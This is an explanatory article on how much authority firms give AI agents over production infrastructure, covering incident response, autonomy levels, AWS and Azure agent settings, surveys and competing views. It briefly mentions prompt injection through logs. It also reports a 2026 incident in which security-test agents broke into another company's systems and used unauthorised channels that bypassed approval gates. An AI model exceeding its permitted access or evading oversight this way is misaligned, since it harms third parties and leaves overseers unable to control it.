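# Will AI remove the need for human oversight of corporate infrastructure?

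## What it means to oversee corporate infrastructure

Corporate infrastructure is the set of shared technical systems that the rest of a company runs on. It includes servers, which the company owns or rents from a cloud provider. Networks carry traffic between those servers and out to customers; they include DNS, which translates names such as web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. Databases hold orders, balances and customer records. Identity and access systems check who a person or program is and what each may use. Security monitoring collects activity records from all of these systems and raises an alarm at signs of an intrusion. Engineers call the live versions of these systems, which customers and staff depend on, "production" to distinguish them from test copies.

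Overseeing corporate infrastructure means controlling who may change it and answering for the result. Companies have traditionally given this job to engineers, who take turns being on call to fix what breaks. AI agents can now do a good part of the same work. These systems use an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, with tools that let them run commands or change settings. Whether they could also take over the oversight depends on what it involves and which systems are at stake.

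Plenty of infrastructure can fail without much harm, but a part is critical if its failure is expensive, spreads, or does damage that nobody can undo. In a 2025 survey by Uptime Institute (2026), which studies data centres, 57% of respondents said their latest major outage cost more than $100,000, and one in five said it cost more than $1 million.

How far a failure spreads depends on how many other systems rely on the one that broke. In October 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage that began when a clean-up process in its DNS software deleted a plan that was still in use. This immediately removed every address for one region's entry point to DynamoDB, a database service. Customers could no longer connect, and neither could the internal AWS services that relied on the database. The deletion also left the software unable to apply further updates, so human operators had to repair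 it by hand. The outage involved ordinary automation and no AI agents.

Reversibility also matters, because it determines how much harm a mistake can still do after someone notices it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, contrasts an agent that saves changes to a source code repository, where an engineer can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends irreversible control commands to a chemical process.

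The risk of an action also depends on its timing. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on site reliability engineering (keeping large services running), gives the example of steering traffic away from a group of machines. The risk is low on a normal day but can be high during a regional peak, when the remaining machines have no spare capacity.

### One incident, from alert to postmortem

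An incident is a period when a service fails, or is about to fail, to do what it should. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in this kind of work, describes one that starts with a new release of a payment service. The release keeps data it may need again in a cache with no size limit, so memory fills up.

Ordinary mechanisms then set each other off, each making the next one worse. Many programs periodically stop to clear unused data out of memory, which is called garbage collection. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its engineering handbook, explains how this becomes a spiral. Clearing memory uses processor time, which slows requests, so more of them are in progress at once and they take up still more memory. Payments slow down, and the checkout page, getting no answer in time, sends its request again.

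Those retries add to the overload. Google's handbook gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later on top of the normal traffic. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and more and more of its capacity goes to handling requests it will reject.

Software detects the problem when response time crosses a limit, and it sends an alert. People chose the limit and what to measure beforehand. In *Incident Management Guide*, which describes Google's own process, Crume, Cepoi and colleagues advise measuring what customers experience instead of a system's internal behaviour, so the alert in this case would report slow payments, not a full cache.

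The next step is triage. Checkout, payments and several queues may all raise alerts about the same problem, and the engineer on call has to recognise that, judge how serious it is and find the team that owns it. For a large incident, Google appoints an incident commander to coordinate and an operations lead to work on the fix. It adapted these roles from the system American emergency services use for wildfires and earthquakes.

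In diagnosis, the engineer looks for the cause, which Zhao and colleagues define as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on. They treat narrowing down the location as a separate, earlier stage. The cause may not be the component with the most alarming numbers. Here it is the release. That can be hard to see at the time because an overloaded service produces secondary symptoms that look like causes, and different teams may own the services at either end of the chain.

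The next step is remediation, an action meant to end the incident. The engineer can restart the service or undo the release, which is called a rollback. A restart empties the memory, so payments speed up and the alert clears, but the faulty cache is still there and starts to fill again. An engineer who mistook this for a recovery would close the incident with the fault still in production. The restart would also have erased the evidence of full memory unless someone had saved it first. A rollback removes the unlimited cache.

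Still, a restart is sometimes reasonable. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another handbook chapter, tells engineers to get the service working as well as possible before they look for the root cause, and to preserve logs while doing so. Restarting to buy time before a rollback would fit that advice. The risks are that engineers mistake the restart for a fix, or restart so many servers at once that the others are overloaded.

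A rollback doesn't always end an incident. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) draws on hundreds of public incident reports to examine 22 failures, at 11 organisations, that continued after the original trigger was gone. Retries sustained more than half of them. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly, for instance by dropping requests. The payment incident is over only when response times and the queues behind the service are back to normal, and someone or something has to check that they are.

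The last stage is learning, in which engineers write a postmortem, an account of what happened and what to change. Google writes its postmortems without blaming individuals. For the payment service, the changes might include a size limit on the cache and a test that catches growing memory use before release.

People have traditionally made the decisions at each of these points, with automation handling the mechanical parts. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) divides the same loop into eight stages, with approval as a separate stage between planning a repair and carrying it out. When one engineer does everything, approval isn't visible as a separate stage because the same person chooses and approves the rollback. Once an agent chooses the rollback, somebody has to decide who approves it.

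### Approving, supervising, reviewing and setting the rules

The most familiar kind of oversight is approval before an action. Engineers call this having a human in the loop, and they call the point where the action waits for permission an approval gate. Microsoft's documentation for its Azure SRE Agent gives an example. The agent reports that a service is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for an administrator to click Approve or Deny. Microsoft recommends this approval mode for production incidents.

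An administrator who approves the payment service's restart permits a safe action that doesn't fix the problem. To do better, the administrator would need to ask why memory was high, which means redoing some of the diagnosis.

In supervision during an action, also called having a human on the loop, the system acts alone while a person watches and can intervene. Google has built what Papapanagiotou and colleagues call a "Red Button" for this purpose, which lets engineers pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone across the whole fleet. The button is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and overload can spread from one group of servers to an entire service in a couple of minutes, according to Google's handbook.

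A firm can let an agent act without intervening and review the record afterwards. Google stores every step its incident agent, AI Operator, takes and compares the agent's choices with what human experts would have done. This kind of review can improve the response to the next incident, but it can't restore data that nobody backed up, so a firm that relies on review alone is assuming that its agent's mistakes will be repairable.

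Setting the rules is a separate task that comes before all of these. Someone has to decide which actions an agent may take, on which systems, under what conditions, and when it must hand the problem to a person. For the payment service, a rule might allow an agent to undo any release less than an hour old but forbid it to touch the customer database. People can still have this task after they have stopped doing the others. At the second-highest level of permission that Zheng and colleagues describe, people set goals and constraints but approve no individual steps, and at the highest level they set only policy. At these levels, a bad outcome is more often due to a badly written rule than to a mistake in carrying out a step, and the rule can go wrong many times before anyone traces the damage back to it.

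### Capability, authority and five levels

An AI agent's operational authority is what it has permission to do to a live system without asking anyone else. This is different from its capability, which is what it is able to do. Companies already draw this distinction for staff. An experienced engineer may know how to change the payment database and still need a colleague's approval first. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, which its developers can make separately from how capable it is.

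Zhao and colleagues formalize the point. At each moment, an agent may query, test, act, call for help or stop. If it acts, the action must belong to a set *A* of actions that need no new human decision. Better evidence can make the agent more certain of its diagnosis, but only people can add actions to *A*.

They use this idea to define five levels of authority, and they graded 22 existing systems on this scale. A system's level depends on the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. The everyday actions in the last column are illustrations.

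| Level | What the system may do | What people must do | An everyday action |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Score, classify or rank the data it receives | Interpret the result and act on it | Ranks services by how unusual their memory use looks |
| L1, copilot | Find, summarise and explain information, and recommend a step | Choose the evidence and carry out every action | Summarises the night's alerts and suggests that the new release is to blame |
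| L2, read-only investigator | Query monitoring data repeatedly, choosing each next query itself | Approve the conclusions and make every change | Searches logs and release records until it finds when memory began to climb |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepare a limited action, and execute it after explicit approval | Authorise the action | Restarts a slow service after an engineer presses Approve |
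| L4, bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and execute reversible actions from a list people approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions | Undoes a release that fails its health checks, then reports it |

The large step is from L2 to L3, where the system first gets write access, meaning permission to change things as well as read them. An L2 agent might diagnose faults better than any engineer in the company but be unable to restart a server, while a simple program that does only one task can be at L4 if that task is safe enough. Each step up also calls for more protection around the system. At L4, Zhao and colleagues require limits on what it can affect, a trial on a small part of the service first, checks on the result and a way to shut it off.

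The same level number can mean different things at different organisations. Google's scale also runs from L0 to L4, but a person still approves every change at L2, and at L3 the agent acts alone in well-defined situations. The two schemes therefore have opposite approval rules at Level 3. Google's L4 also goes further than Zhao's because it includes agents that plan and carry out a whole sequence of repairs for problems no written procedure covers.

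One agent can have several levels of autonomy at once. AI Operator needs a person to approve critical operations but handles minor incidents alone. The software that carries out its actions also sends a request to an engineer if it finds the risk unusually high, even when the agent could normally proceed alone. An agent's autonomy therefore depends on the action, the system and the time.

### Scripts, agents and being in charge

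Machines were changing production without permission long before AI agents. Google's scheduling software checks whether programs are healthy and restarts the ones that aren't, and no engineer approves each restart. The AWS clean-up process that deleted the DNS plan had comparable freedom. These are fixed scripts: given the same inputs they follow the same path, so an engineer can read the path in advance and test it. (That doesn't make them safe, as AWS found.)

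An AI agent chooses each step based on what it has just found. Microsoft notes that the same symptom may lead its agent to restart a service in one case and add capacity in another. This flexibility is useful because the payment incident needs that kind of judgement, but it also means that nobody can review all of the agent's steps beforehand. Malesevic and Heiser, in *AI in SRE*, a Google post that accompanies the white paper, describe AI-based systems as "not always deterministic" and see no need to replace conventional automation that already works. Eshun and colleagues would similarly use fixed rules for known failures and agents for failures whose diagnosis depends on context.

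So the question of whether AI will remove the need for human oversight can mean two things. The first is whether people will stop approving individual actions. They stopped years ago for narrow, repeatable ones, and the open issue is how far agents will extend this to actions that take judgement. The second is whether people will stop being in charge, which involves deciding what agents may do, being able to withdraw that permission, and answering for the outcome. A firm could give up nearly all approvals and still do all three. Zheng and colleagues hold that even at their highest level accountability rests with the organisation that delegated the authority, and Zhao and colleagues write that "responsibility remains organizational".

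The two questions overlap on engineers' skill. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect engineers to move from handling incidents to designing the limits on agents, and they call it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that cannot scale. Zhao and colleagues list the loss of routine practice among the established risks of automation. If the engineers who write the rule for the payment service have never worked out why a restart fixed a problem only temporarily, they may well permit restarts in the rule and leave out the release.

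## How much authority firms give AI agents now

Most AI agents in published research can't change a live system, and the main commercial ones normally ask a person for approval before doing so. Some products let firms turn off this approval step. It is hard to establish how many firms have done so, because research papers, surveys and product documentation each cover a different part of the question.

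### Published systems

Zhao and colleagues graded 22 systems, all built on language models and drawn from a search of research up to August 2026. Fourteen only give advice (L1), six investigate without changing anything (L2), and two make changes on their own within narrow limits (L4). None works at L3, where an agent makes a change after a person approves it.

The grades reflect what each system did in tests, which may be less than its designers intended. One system writes scripts that configure servers. Running the scripts in production would change machines, but the developers only tested whether they worked, so the system counts as L1. In another system, mABC, several specialised agents vote on the cause of a failure. It is also L1, because the agents only discuss the evidence they are given and never look for more.

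Two of the systems make changes. Nissist works from troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its software supports and passing the rest to the on-call engineer. STRATUS repairs faults in test environments and can undo its own changes.

The gap at L3 is odd, since having an agent ask for approval is the obvious way to first give it write access. One possible reason is that a test at L3 needs engineers on hand to approve the agent's actions, while a benchmark can run without them. Commercial products are often at L3.

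### Evidence thins as authority rises

Zhao and colleagues also graded how well researchers had tested each system. The examples in the last column apply their grades to the faulty payment service described earlier.

| Grade | What the researchers did | What it can establish | With the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0, concept | Described a design without testing it | That the design is feasible | A diagram of an agent that would fix memory faults |
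| E1, benchmark | Tested it on public or constructed data, including planted faults | How it compares with other systems, but not how it handles failures that arise naturally | Plant a faulty cache in a test copy and see whether the agent finds it |
| E2, production replay | Ran it on records of real past incidents | How it does on a realistic mix of problems, with the benefit of hindsight | Give it last year's payment incidents |
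| E3, deployment or user study | Let people use it, or ran it alongside real work | That people use it, but not that results improved | Have on-call engineers try it and report whether it helped |
| E4, controlled outcome | Compared results in production with and without it | Whether services recover better, and what harm it does | Let it handle some incidents and compare recovery times and side effects |

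Twelve of the 22 systems reach E3, but most of that evidence concerns advice or investigation. Nissist's E3 grade comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS is at E1. The only E4 result Zhao and colleagues found, even in the wider literature, is for Narya, an older system with a small set of permitted actions.

This pattern exists because researchers can test advice on old incidents without risk, but testing whether an agent's restarts help requires letting it restart real servers, including when it is wrong. A firm that wants proof before it grants authority therefore has to grant some to get the best proof. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with an action that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically, which limits the harm and effort involved in testing.

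The grades also help guard against reading too much into the phrase "used in production", which can be true of a system without showing how well its AI works. Microsoft's RCACopilot, for example, has one component that gathers diagnostic data and another that uses a language model to explain the cause of an incident. The first ran in production. The researchers tested the second on a year of past incidents, so Zhao and colleagues don't count the deployment as evidence that the explanations are right. FLASH's developers tested their system on 250 production incidents but gave it prepared outputs instead of live results from its diagnostic tools.

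### What the audit can miss

An audit of published systems is better evidence of what researchers have tested than of what companies do. Zhao and colleagues included only work that reported an evaluation or a design framework, and excluded marketing claims. Those criteria are sensible for a review of evidence, but they could leave out a product with thousands of customers. Google's AI Operator, which handles minor incidents alone, isn't among the 22 systems.

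The systems are also fairly old for this field. Thirteen appeared in 2024 or earlier and only one in 2026, so most were built on much weaker models than those now on sale. The audit leaves out general coding agents. If an engineer gives a coding agent the password to a live database, the firm has delegated a great deal of operational authority, but the audit would not reflect it.

Most of these gaps would lead the audit to understate agents' authority, so commercial agents probably have more than it suggests. The audit's finding about evidence is harder to dismiss, because even if a vendor has better unpublished results, customers can't check them before deciding what to permit.

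### Surveys of practice

*Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* (Faye, 2026) reports a survey of 25 technology and security leaders by the analyst firm theCUBE Research. The firm conducted it for an industry summit run by theCUBE, a related broadcasting business. Nineteen of the 25 had agents in production, and none of those 19 let agents take high-risk actions without human involvement. Krista Case, an analyst at theCUBE Research, said companies are "leaning on human approval to secure and govern these AI actions".

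All 19 firms require a person for high-risk actions, but a sizeable minority of other firms may not. If 15% of all firms with agents in production allowed such actions without a person, a random sample of 19 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. A small panel of senior leaders may not be close to random either. Firms that have thought hard about the risks may be more willing to discuss them, or less, and the result doesn't show which.

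The wording is also ambiguous. One firm may consider restarting a payment server high-risk while another considers it routine, and "human involvement" could mean approving each action beforehand or watching it on a screen. The study does show that firms commonly require a person for the most dangerous actions, and none of these 19 firms reported an exception. It can't establish how many let agents do ordinary repairs alone.

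*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) likewise reports, without figures, that most businesses have a person review an agent's critical decisions before it acts. The article covers the launch of AWS Greenlight, a service that checks whether agents keep to their rules. It also reports that many users think waiting for review defeats the purpose of automation, so firms may not want to keep this arrangement.

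### The claim that 57% will remove humans

*The end of the human in the loop*, an article on the technology news site Techstrong.ai, says that 57% of IT leaders expect to remove humans from the decision-making loop within a year. It attributes the figure to *State of AI for Networking 2026*, a report by Extreme Networks, which surveyed 200 senior technology executives. Extreme Networks makes networking equipment and software, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting automated networks.

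The 57% figure is what executives expect. The same survey also found, though this is quoted less often, that 60% of the organisations currently keep a human in the loop. If both percentages are shares of the same 200 people, between 17% and 57% of them have a person in the loop today and expect to remove that person within a year. The minimum is 17% because the two percentages add up to 117%.

Even 17% would be a large change in one year. But executives who expect to remove people from the loop might mean only that nobody will approve changes to Wi-Fi settings, or they might mean that nobody will approve anything. The 40% who don't report a human in the loop haven't necessarily given agents more authority than the others have. Some may let agents act alone, while others may have no agents capable of acting.

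Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to technology executives, got a very different result from its own survey in September 2025. Only 15% of IT application leaders said they were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. That figure includes leaders who were only considering them, so the share that had deployed one was at most 15%.

The two surveys conflict less than they appear to. The later one asked about the coming year, and AI changed a lot between them. They also asked different people. Gartner's respondents manage business applications, and when asked where agents would matter most, 64% put analytics and business intelligence in their top three and 55% put customer service there. People who run networks may well be more willing to automate them, since much of that work is already automated. Still, neither percentage measures how many firms let an agent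 restart a server at night with nobody watching, which is the practice that matters here.

### What AWS's agent may do

Product documentation is firmer evidence, but it covers only what an agent may do by default and what else the customer can switch on. AWS's product, AWS Ops Agent, was called AWS DevOps Agent until late 2026.

For the agent's first months, AWS gave it no tools that could change a customer's systems, except those for opening tickets and support cases. AWS presented this limit as a safety feature. An operations agent reads logs and other text that an attacker may be able to write to, and an instruction hidden there can't make the agent damage a server if it has no tools to change one.

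Since 25 August 2026, AWS customers have been able to ask the agent to carry out "directed actions", according to *What's new*, the company's log of product changes. Read-only actions are on by default, while actions that create or modify something are off.

Before the agent can make changes, an administrator must give it a role, which is a set of permissions in the customer's account, and enable agent actions in the settings, as Takayama found by testing the feature in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (2026). Even then, a person must approve every change.

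The role can be very broad. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), a ready-made version that customers can use, permits almost everything except the use of services that manage identities, credentials and accounts. This is the upper limit on the agent's access, and the agent never has all of it at once. If an engineer approves a new network route, the agent receives temporary credentials for only that operation on that resource. It also has to choose from a list of supported actions that AWS maintains.

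That list blocked a repair in one of Takayama's tests. In the first test, Takayama broke a database connection by deleting a firewall rule. The agent investigated and proposed a repair but couldn't make it, because adding a firewall rule wasn't a supported action. In the second test, the fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval, Takayama clicked to approve, and the agent added the route and restored the application. Both repairs were network changes that the customer's role permitted, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the role alone.

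Even with approval, the agent can't delete servers, storage, database tables or other resources. Takayama quotes AWS's explanation that operators should do this themselves with their own credentials. The agent also can't change permissions boundaries, since these constrain it, or pass a role to another service, which could indirectly give it wider access.

AWS has since extended the feature but kept the approval rule. Its *Document history* records that AWS added more actions in outside tools such as GitHub and PagerDuty on 20 November, and on 2 December published guidance on running a repair plan one stage at a time, with ways to stop the plan and undo its changes. According to AWS, the agent proposes the exact operation for each step, what it will affect and how to roll it back, and runs nothing until a person approves.

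Customers can get around some of these limits by connecting their own tools. Before the August change, AWS warned that such tools might not have the same security controls as its own and told customers to make sure they were read-only. A firm that ignores this advice could give the agent more power than it has under the standard settings.

### What Microsoft's agent may do

Customers can give Azure SRE Agent more authority by removing the approval step. Its permissions determine which systems it can reach and change, and its run mode determines whether it must ask for approval before acting.

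An administrator chooses an agent's permissions during setup. Microsoft offers a Reader level, at which the agent can only look, and a Privileged level, at which it can also make changes. According to Microsoft, if someone asks a Reader agent to restart a service, it can request an administrator's authorization, use the administrator's permissions for that one operation and then return to its own.

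The run mode is either Review, the approval mode described earlier, or Autonomous, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. As of June 2026, new agents were in Review mode by default. But Microsoft listed Autonomous as the default for scheduled tasks and for incident response plans, which customers add to tell the agent how to handle a certain type of incident.

This fits poorly with Microsoft's own advice, which is to use Review for production incidents and keep Autonomous for test systems and routine jobs such as daily health checks and cost reports. The agent-wide mode applies only where a plan or task has no mode of its own. An administrator who knows that the agent defaults to Review could easily add a plan for production without realising that the plan has its own setting.

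Permissions may still stop an agent in Autonomous mode. If an agent with Reader permissions tries to restart a server at three in the morning, it has to ask an administrator for access and wait. To make changes unattended, an agent needs both Autonomous mode and sufficient permissions of its own.

With both, the agent can run any action available through Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft. That goes beyond the reversible, pre-approved actions of Zhao's L4, unless the owner limits the agent's permissions and plans to such actions.

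Review mode requires approval only for changes to Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send emails, post to Teams or query outside data sources without approval, unless the customer adds separate controls. These actions can't take down a server, but a wrong diagnosis posted to the whole team might lead engineers to investigate the wrong fault.

The administrator who approves an infrastructure change may be someone other than the person who set up the work. In an example in Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, a manager gives the approval.

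Microsoft advises customers to start in Review for two to four weeks, then switch the proposals they always approve to Autonomous. This is a reasonable way to learn what an agent tends to propose, but a month of approvals would be E3 evidence at best on Zhao's scale. It shows that people accepted the proposals, but someone would have to check what happened to the service afterwards to know whether accepting them was right.

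### Security work

Security teams also have to choose how much authority to give agents, over a different set of actions. Closing an alert changes nothing in production, but if the alert was real, the intruder is still there and nobody is looking any more. Isolating a computer from the network stops an intruder and also interrupts whatever the computer was doing. Disabling an account can shut out a thief who has stolen a password, but if the agent is wrong, it shuts out an employee or a program that takes payments.

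Disconnecting a computer or disabling an account is easier to reverse than deleting data, because an engineer can usually restore access in minutes. The harm comes from the interruption and depends heavily on which computer or account the agent picks. A rule that lets an agent isolate an office laptop may be quite safe, but using the same rule to isolate the payment database would cause an outage.

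The two operations agents have limited authority here, at least when used as their makers recommend. Microsoft advises using Review for security alerts. AWS leaves identity services out of its ready-made policy, so an agent with that policy can't disable an account those services manage. Isolating a server on AWS would often require changing its firewall rules, and in Takayama's test the agent couldn't make at least one kind of firewall change.

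However, both products are built mainly to keep services running. Tools for security teams may well have looser defaults, because an intruder can do more damage the longer a decision takes. The leaders in theCUBE's study included people from security, but it is unclear whether they would count isolating a single laptop as high-risk.

### Authority by type of action

The table draws on the two products' documented behaviour, the audit and the surveys. A cell marked "weak" relies on a single test, a general statement applied to a particular action, or vendors' defaults and advice without data on what customers choose.

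| Action | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent | Authority firms usually grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and settings | Alone, by default | Alone, where it has permission | Acts alone |
| Diagnose a fault | Alone, starting from an alarm or ticket | Alone, in either mode | Acts alone, and a person decides what to do about the result |
| Restart a service | After approval, if AWS supports the action (weak) | After approval in Review, alone in Autonomous | Approval in production, alone on test systems (weak) |
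| Scale, meaning add or remove capacity | After approval, if AWS supports the action (weak) | After approval in Review, alone in Autonomous | Approval in production, alone on test systems (weak) |
| Isolate a computer | After approval, if AWS supports the steps involved (weak) | Review recommended for security alerts (weak) | A person decides (weak) |
| Change network rules | Added a route after approval but couldn't add a firewall rule, in Takayama's test (weak) | After approval in Review, alone in Autonomous (weak) | Approval (weak) |
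| Delete data | Refuses to delete storage or database tables, even with approval | Depends on its permissions and mode (weak) | A person does it (weak) |

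## Three views on who should control critical systems

Vendors, consultants and researchers disagree about how much more autonomy firms should give agents. Some expect people to leave routine operations because machines work faster, cost less and don't get tired (the automation view). Others want a person to keep the decision on any action that could do serious damage (the approval view). A third group wants people to write limits for software to enforce, and to stop approving individual actions (the limits view).

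Few people hold one of these views about every action. A consultant may expect agents to take over password resets and still want a person to approve the deletion of a database. Many of the advocates sell products or services, which may influence the drawbacks they mention but doesn't make them wrong.

### The automation view

McKinsey's *Reimagining tech infrastructure for (and with) agentic AI* makes the economic case for automation. The consulting firm, which sells advice on this kind of change, expects IT infrastructure costs to double or triple by 2030 while budgets stay about the same. Developers are also working faster and asking for more. McKinsey argues that an IT department can't keep up if every request has to wait for a person.

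McKinsey estimates from its own experience that agents can automate 60 to 80% of routine infrastructure work "over time", and that early deployments cut running costs by 20 to 40%. In one of its examples, a multinational's help desk that handles about 450,000 requests a year automated up to 80% of them and moved half of its staff's capacity to other work.

Software vendors expect similar changes. In IT Brew's *Ask AI, then IT*, Vedant Sampath of Nexthink, which sells software for managing employees' computers, predicts that AI will at first "drastically reduce the size of the support desk". Bob De Caux of IFS, an industrial software company, also expects less human involvement, but not for some time.

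McKinsey's estimate covers only routine work, so if half of a team's work is routine, it comes to 30 to 40% of the total. McKinsey doesn't say how long "over time" means and publishes no method for checking the figure. The estimate is also about who does the work, and an agent can do nearly all of a job while a person still approves the result. McKinsey also writes in the same article that "high-impact actions require human approval", so it takes the automation view of routine work and the approval view of dangerous work.

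*Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026), a research agenda, goes further and envisions cloud infrastructure that repairs and resizes itself under the control of AI agents. It says wide adoption will depend on progress in showing that the agents' actions are safe and in auditing them afterwards.

### Autonomic computing and NoOps

The prediction is about 25 years old. In its 2001 manifesto, *Autonomic Computing*, IBM warned that at the current rate of growth "there will not be enough skilled I/T people" to keep the world's computers running. IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) then detailed a remedy in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They proposed systems that would manage themselves once administrators had given them goals, much as the nervous system controls the heart rate without conscious thought. IBM sold servers, databases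 and management software, so it stood to gain if customers wanted such systems.

Kephart and Chess expected software to first collect information, then give advice, and then make minor decisions as people came to trust it. In their main example, an accounting system installs a five-module upgrade, and tests a few minutes later find wrong output from three of the modules. The system immediately returns to the old version, uses its logs to identify the faulty module, and sends a report to a programmer, who fixes the code.

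People still had two jobs in this vision, fixing code and setting goals. Kephart and Chess thought setting goals would become more dangerous. Self-managing systems would reduce human error overall but would "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake in the goals, and such a mistake would be very hard to trace.

Researchers largely ignored that warning. In a conference talk, Kephart (2011) counted more than 8,000 papers and 200 patents on autonomic computing, but found that work on how people would interact with these systems had never been common and had died out by 2006. Technical progress was also uneven, and Kephart called for more work on systems that configure, repair and protect themselves. Meanwhile, with cloud computing, fewer companies ran their own machines, and more of the burden of automation fell on the cloud providers.

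The prediction returned as "NoOps", short for "no operations", a term that Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri coined in *I Don't Want DevOps. I Want NoOps* (2011). Developers would "never have to speak with an operations professional again" because they could get servers from the cloud on demand, though operations staff would still run the underlying infrastructure. InfoQ's *NoOps* (2012) describes a bolder forecast by Lucas Carlson, whose company AppFog sold a platform of this kind. He expected developers at start-ups to cut the time they spent on operations from 40% to 5% by 2013.

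Netflix became the leading example. Its cloud architect, Adrian Cockcroft, reported that developers released their own code and that software decided how many servers to run. Developers had once spent hours a week on meetings and requests for capacity. In a blog post quoted by IT World Canada, Cockcroft wrote that they now got capacity themselves in seconds. Computerwoche's *NoOps debate grows heated* reports that most of the original operations team left and a smaller one took over.

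But alerts still went to people. At Netflix they went to the developers, who took turns being on call and so took over much of the repair work. John Allspaw, who ran operations at the online marketplace Etsy, objected that "NoOps" described something that still had operations. In his own post, republished by CodeProject as *Ops DevOps and NoOps at Netflix*, Cockcroft acknowledged that some Netflix teams still did traditional operations. Netflix (2018) described running a critical service in 2012 as "laborious", with problems bouncing between teams that struggled to find the cause.

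Automation had taken over ordering servers, adjusting capacity and much of the release process. People still had to diagnose unfamiliar faults, be on call, and build and maintain the new automation. Some of the old work had moved to the cloud providers, which, as InfoQ pointed out, employed huge numbers of operations specialists. Data Center Knowledge's *NoOps* concludes that full NoOps "remains a pipe dream" but is slowly getting closer.

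This history is weaker evidence against the automation view than it may seem. The tools of 2003 and 2011 mostly automated steps that an engineer could write down in advance. People still did the diagnosis because nobody could write down how to do it, but AI agents have begun to do it. The history is better evidence that automation shifts work as well as removing it, and that setting goals becomes more important as lower-level work is automated.

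### The approval view

Few of the changes a company makes could do lasting damage, so having a person approve each of those adds little work and might prevent a disaster. The person may also know something that isn't in the agent's data, such as that an apparently unused database holds the only copy of records auditors have asked for. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, would have an agent pause when it needs human authority, judgement about context or a clearer idea of what the user wants.

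*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, states, "Full autonomy is rarely appropriate for deployed agents." It treats the placement of approval gates as a setting that a firm can adjust for each task and tool.

Holders of this view want a person to approve only some actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, divides actions into three groups. An agent may read and search freely. It may take a recoverable action, such as editing a file, if it tells the user, who can then undo it. It must wait for approval before doing anything irreversible or high-stakes, such as deleting data. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) similarly sorts actions by reversibility and potential damage, but adds a group that the software always blocks. Under this framework, a person decides only on actions that the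 firm has neither forbidden nor allowed in advance.

In *When the machine should stop and call a human*, written for a business audience, Tae Bolling (2026) argues that firms need to decide when a person should be "involved, not just notified". Bolling's company, Bridge IR, sells AI tools for investor relations. The article's main evidence is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach ran for three days before OpenAI's security team realised that its own agents were responsible.

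That incident supports the limits view at least as well. An approval gate works only if agents have to pass through it, and these agents had found unauthorised ways to communicate and act. Requiring human approval would have helped only if something had also stopped them from bypassing the gate.

The approval itself can also be weak. Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, calls for verifiable authorization. A recorded click is little evidence of human approval if an agent or an intruder could have made it.

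Companies that sell agents have their own reasons to let customers approve changes. Approval reassures cautious buyers, and a customer who approved a bad change may find it harder to blame the vendor.

### The limits view

Pat Casey, chief technology officer of ServiceNow, told IT Brew that more customers are asking how to handle simple support requests without a person involved. He advises putting more technical controls around AI agents and giving each agent the same access an employee in that job would have. He reasons that companies already know how to get good results from imperfect staff. An agent, "just like a human being", can make an honest mistake, or an outsider can turn it against the company. ServiceNow sells software for running IT departments, including agents and tools for controlling them, so it profits when customers follow this advice.

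Security vendors make a similar argument. In SiliconANGLE's *Agent security in focus for Delinea* (2026), Art Gilliland, chief executive of Delinea, argues for authorizing agents in real time, with software deciding on each request as it arrives. Delinea sells software that controls access to sensitive systems.

The best argument for the limits view is the number of changes that need review. Large companies will deploy agents by the thousand, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026). If 1,000 agents each proposed ten changes a day and a reviewer spent two minutes on each change, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour days just to review them. A software check takes a fraction of a second, and it works the same way on the ten-thousandth request as on the first.

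There is also a technical argument for keeping the check separate from the agent. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that, because nobody can guarantee that a language model's output is correct or follows company policy, every proposed action should go through fixed rules outside the model, and through a simulation, before anything changes in production. A rule against deleting databases would block a deletion even when a fluent but wrong explanation might persuade a tired engineer to approve it. However, this approach moves some of the risk to the simulation, which is useful only as long as it matches the real system.

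Some coding agents already work partly in this way, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). OpenAI's Codex can run commands without asking inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm, and asks the user only when it needs to go outside it. Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. In both cases, a person makes one decision that covers many steps.

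The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), which hosts widely used open-source cloud software, predicted that AI would run three kinds of control with almost no human involvement: standard designs for new systems, hard limits on what anyone may change, and recovery from failures. The foundation would keep manual review for high-risk decisions to deliberately add what it calls "strategic friction".

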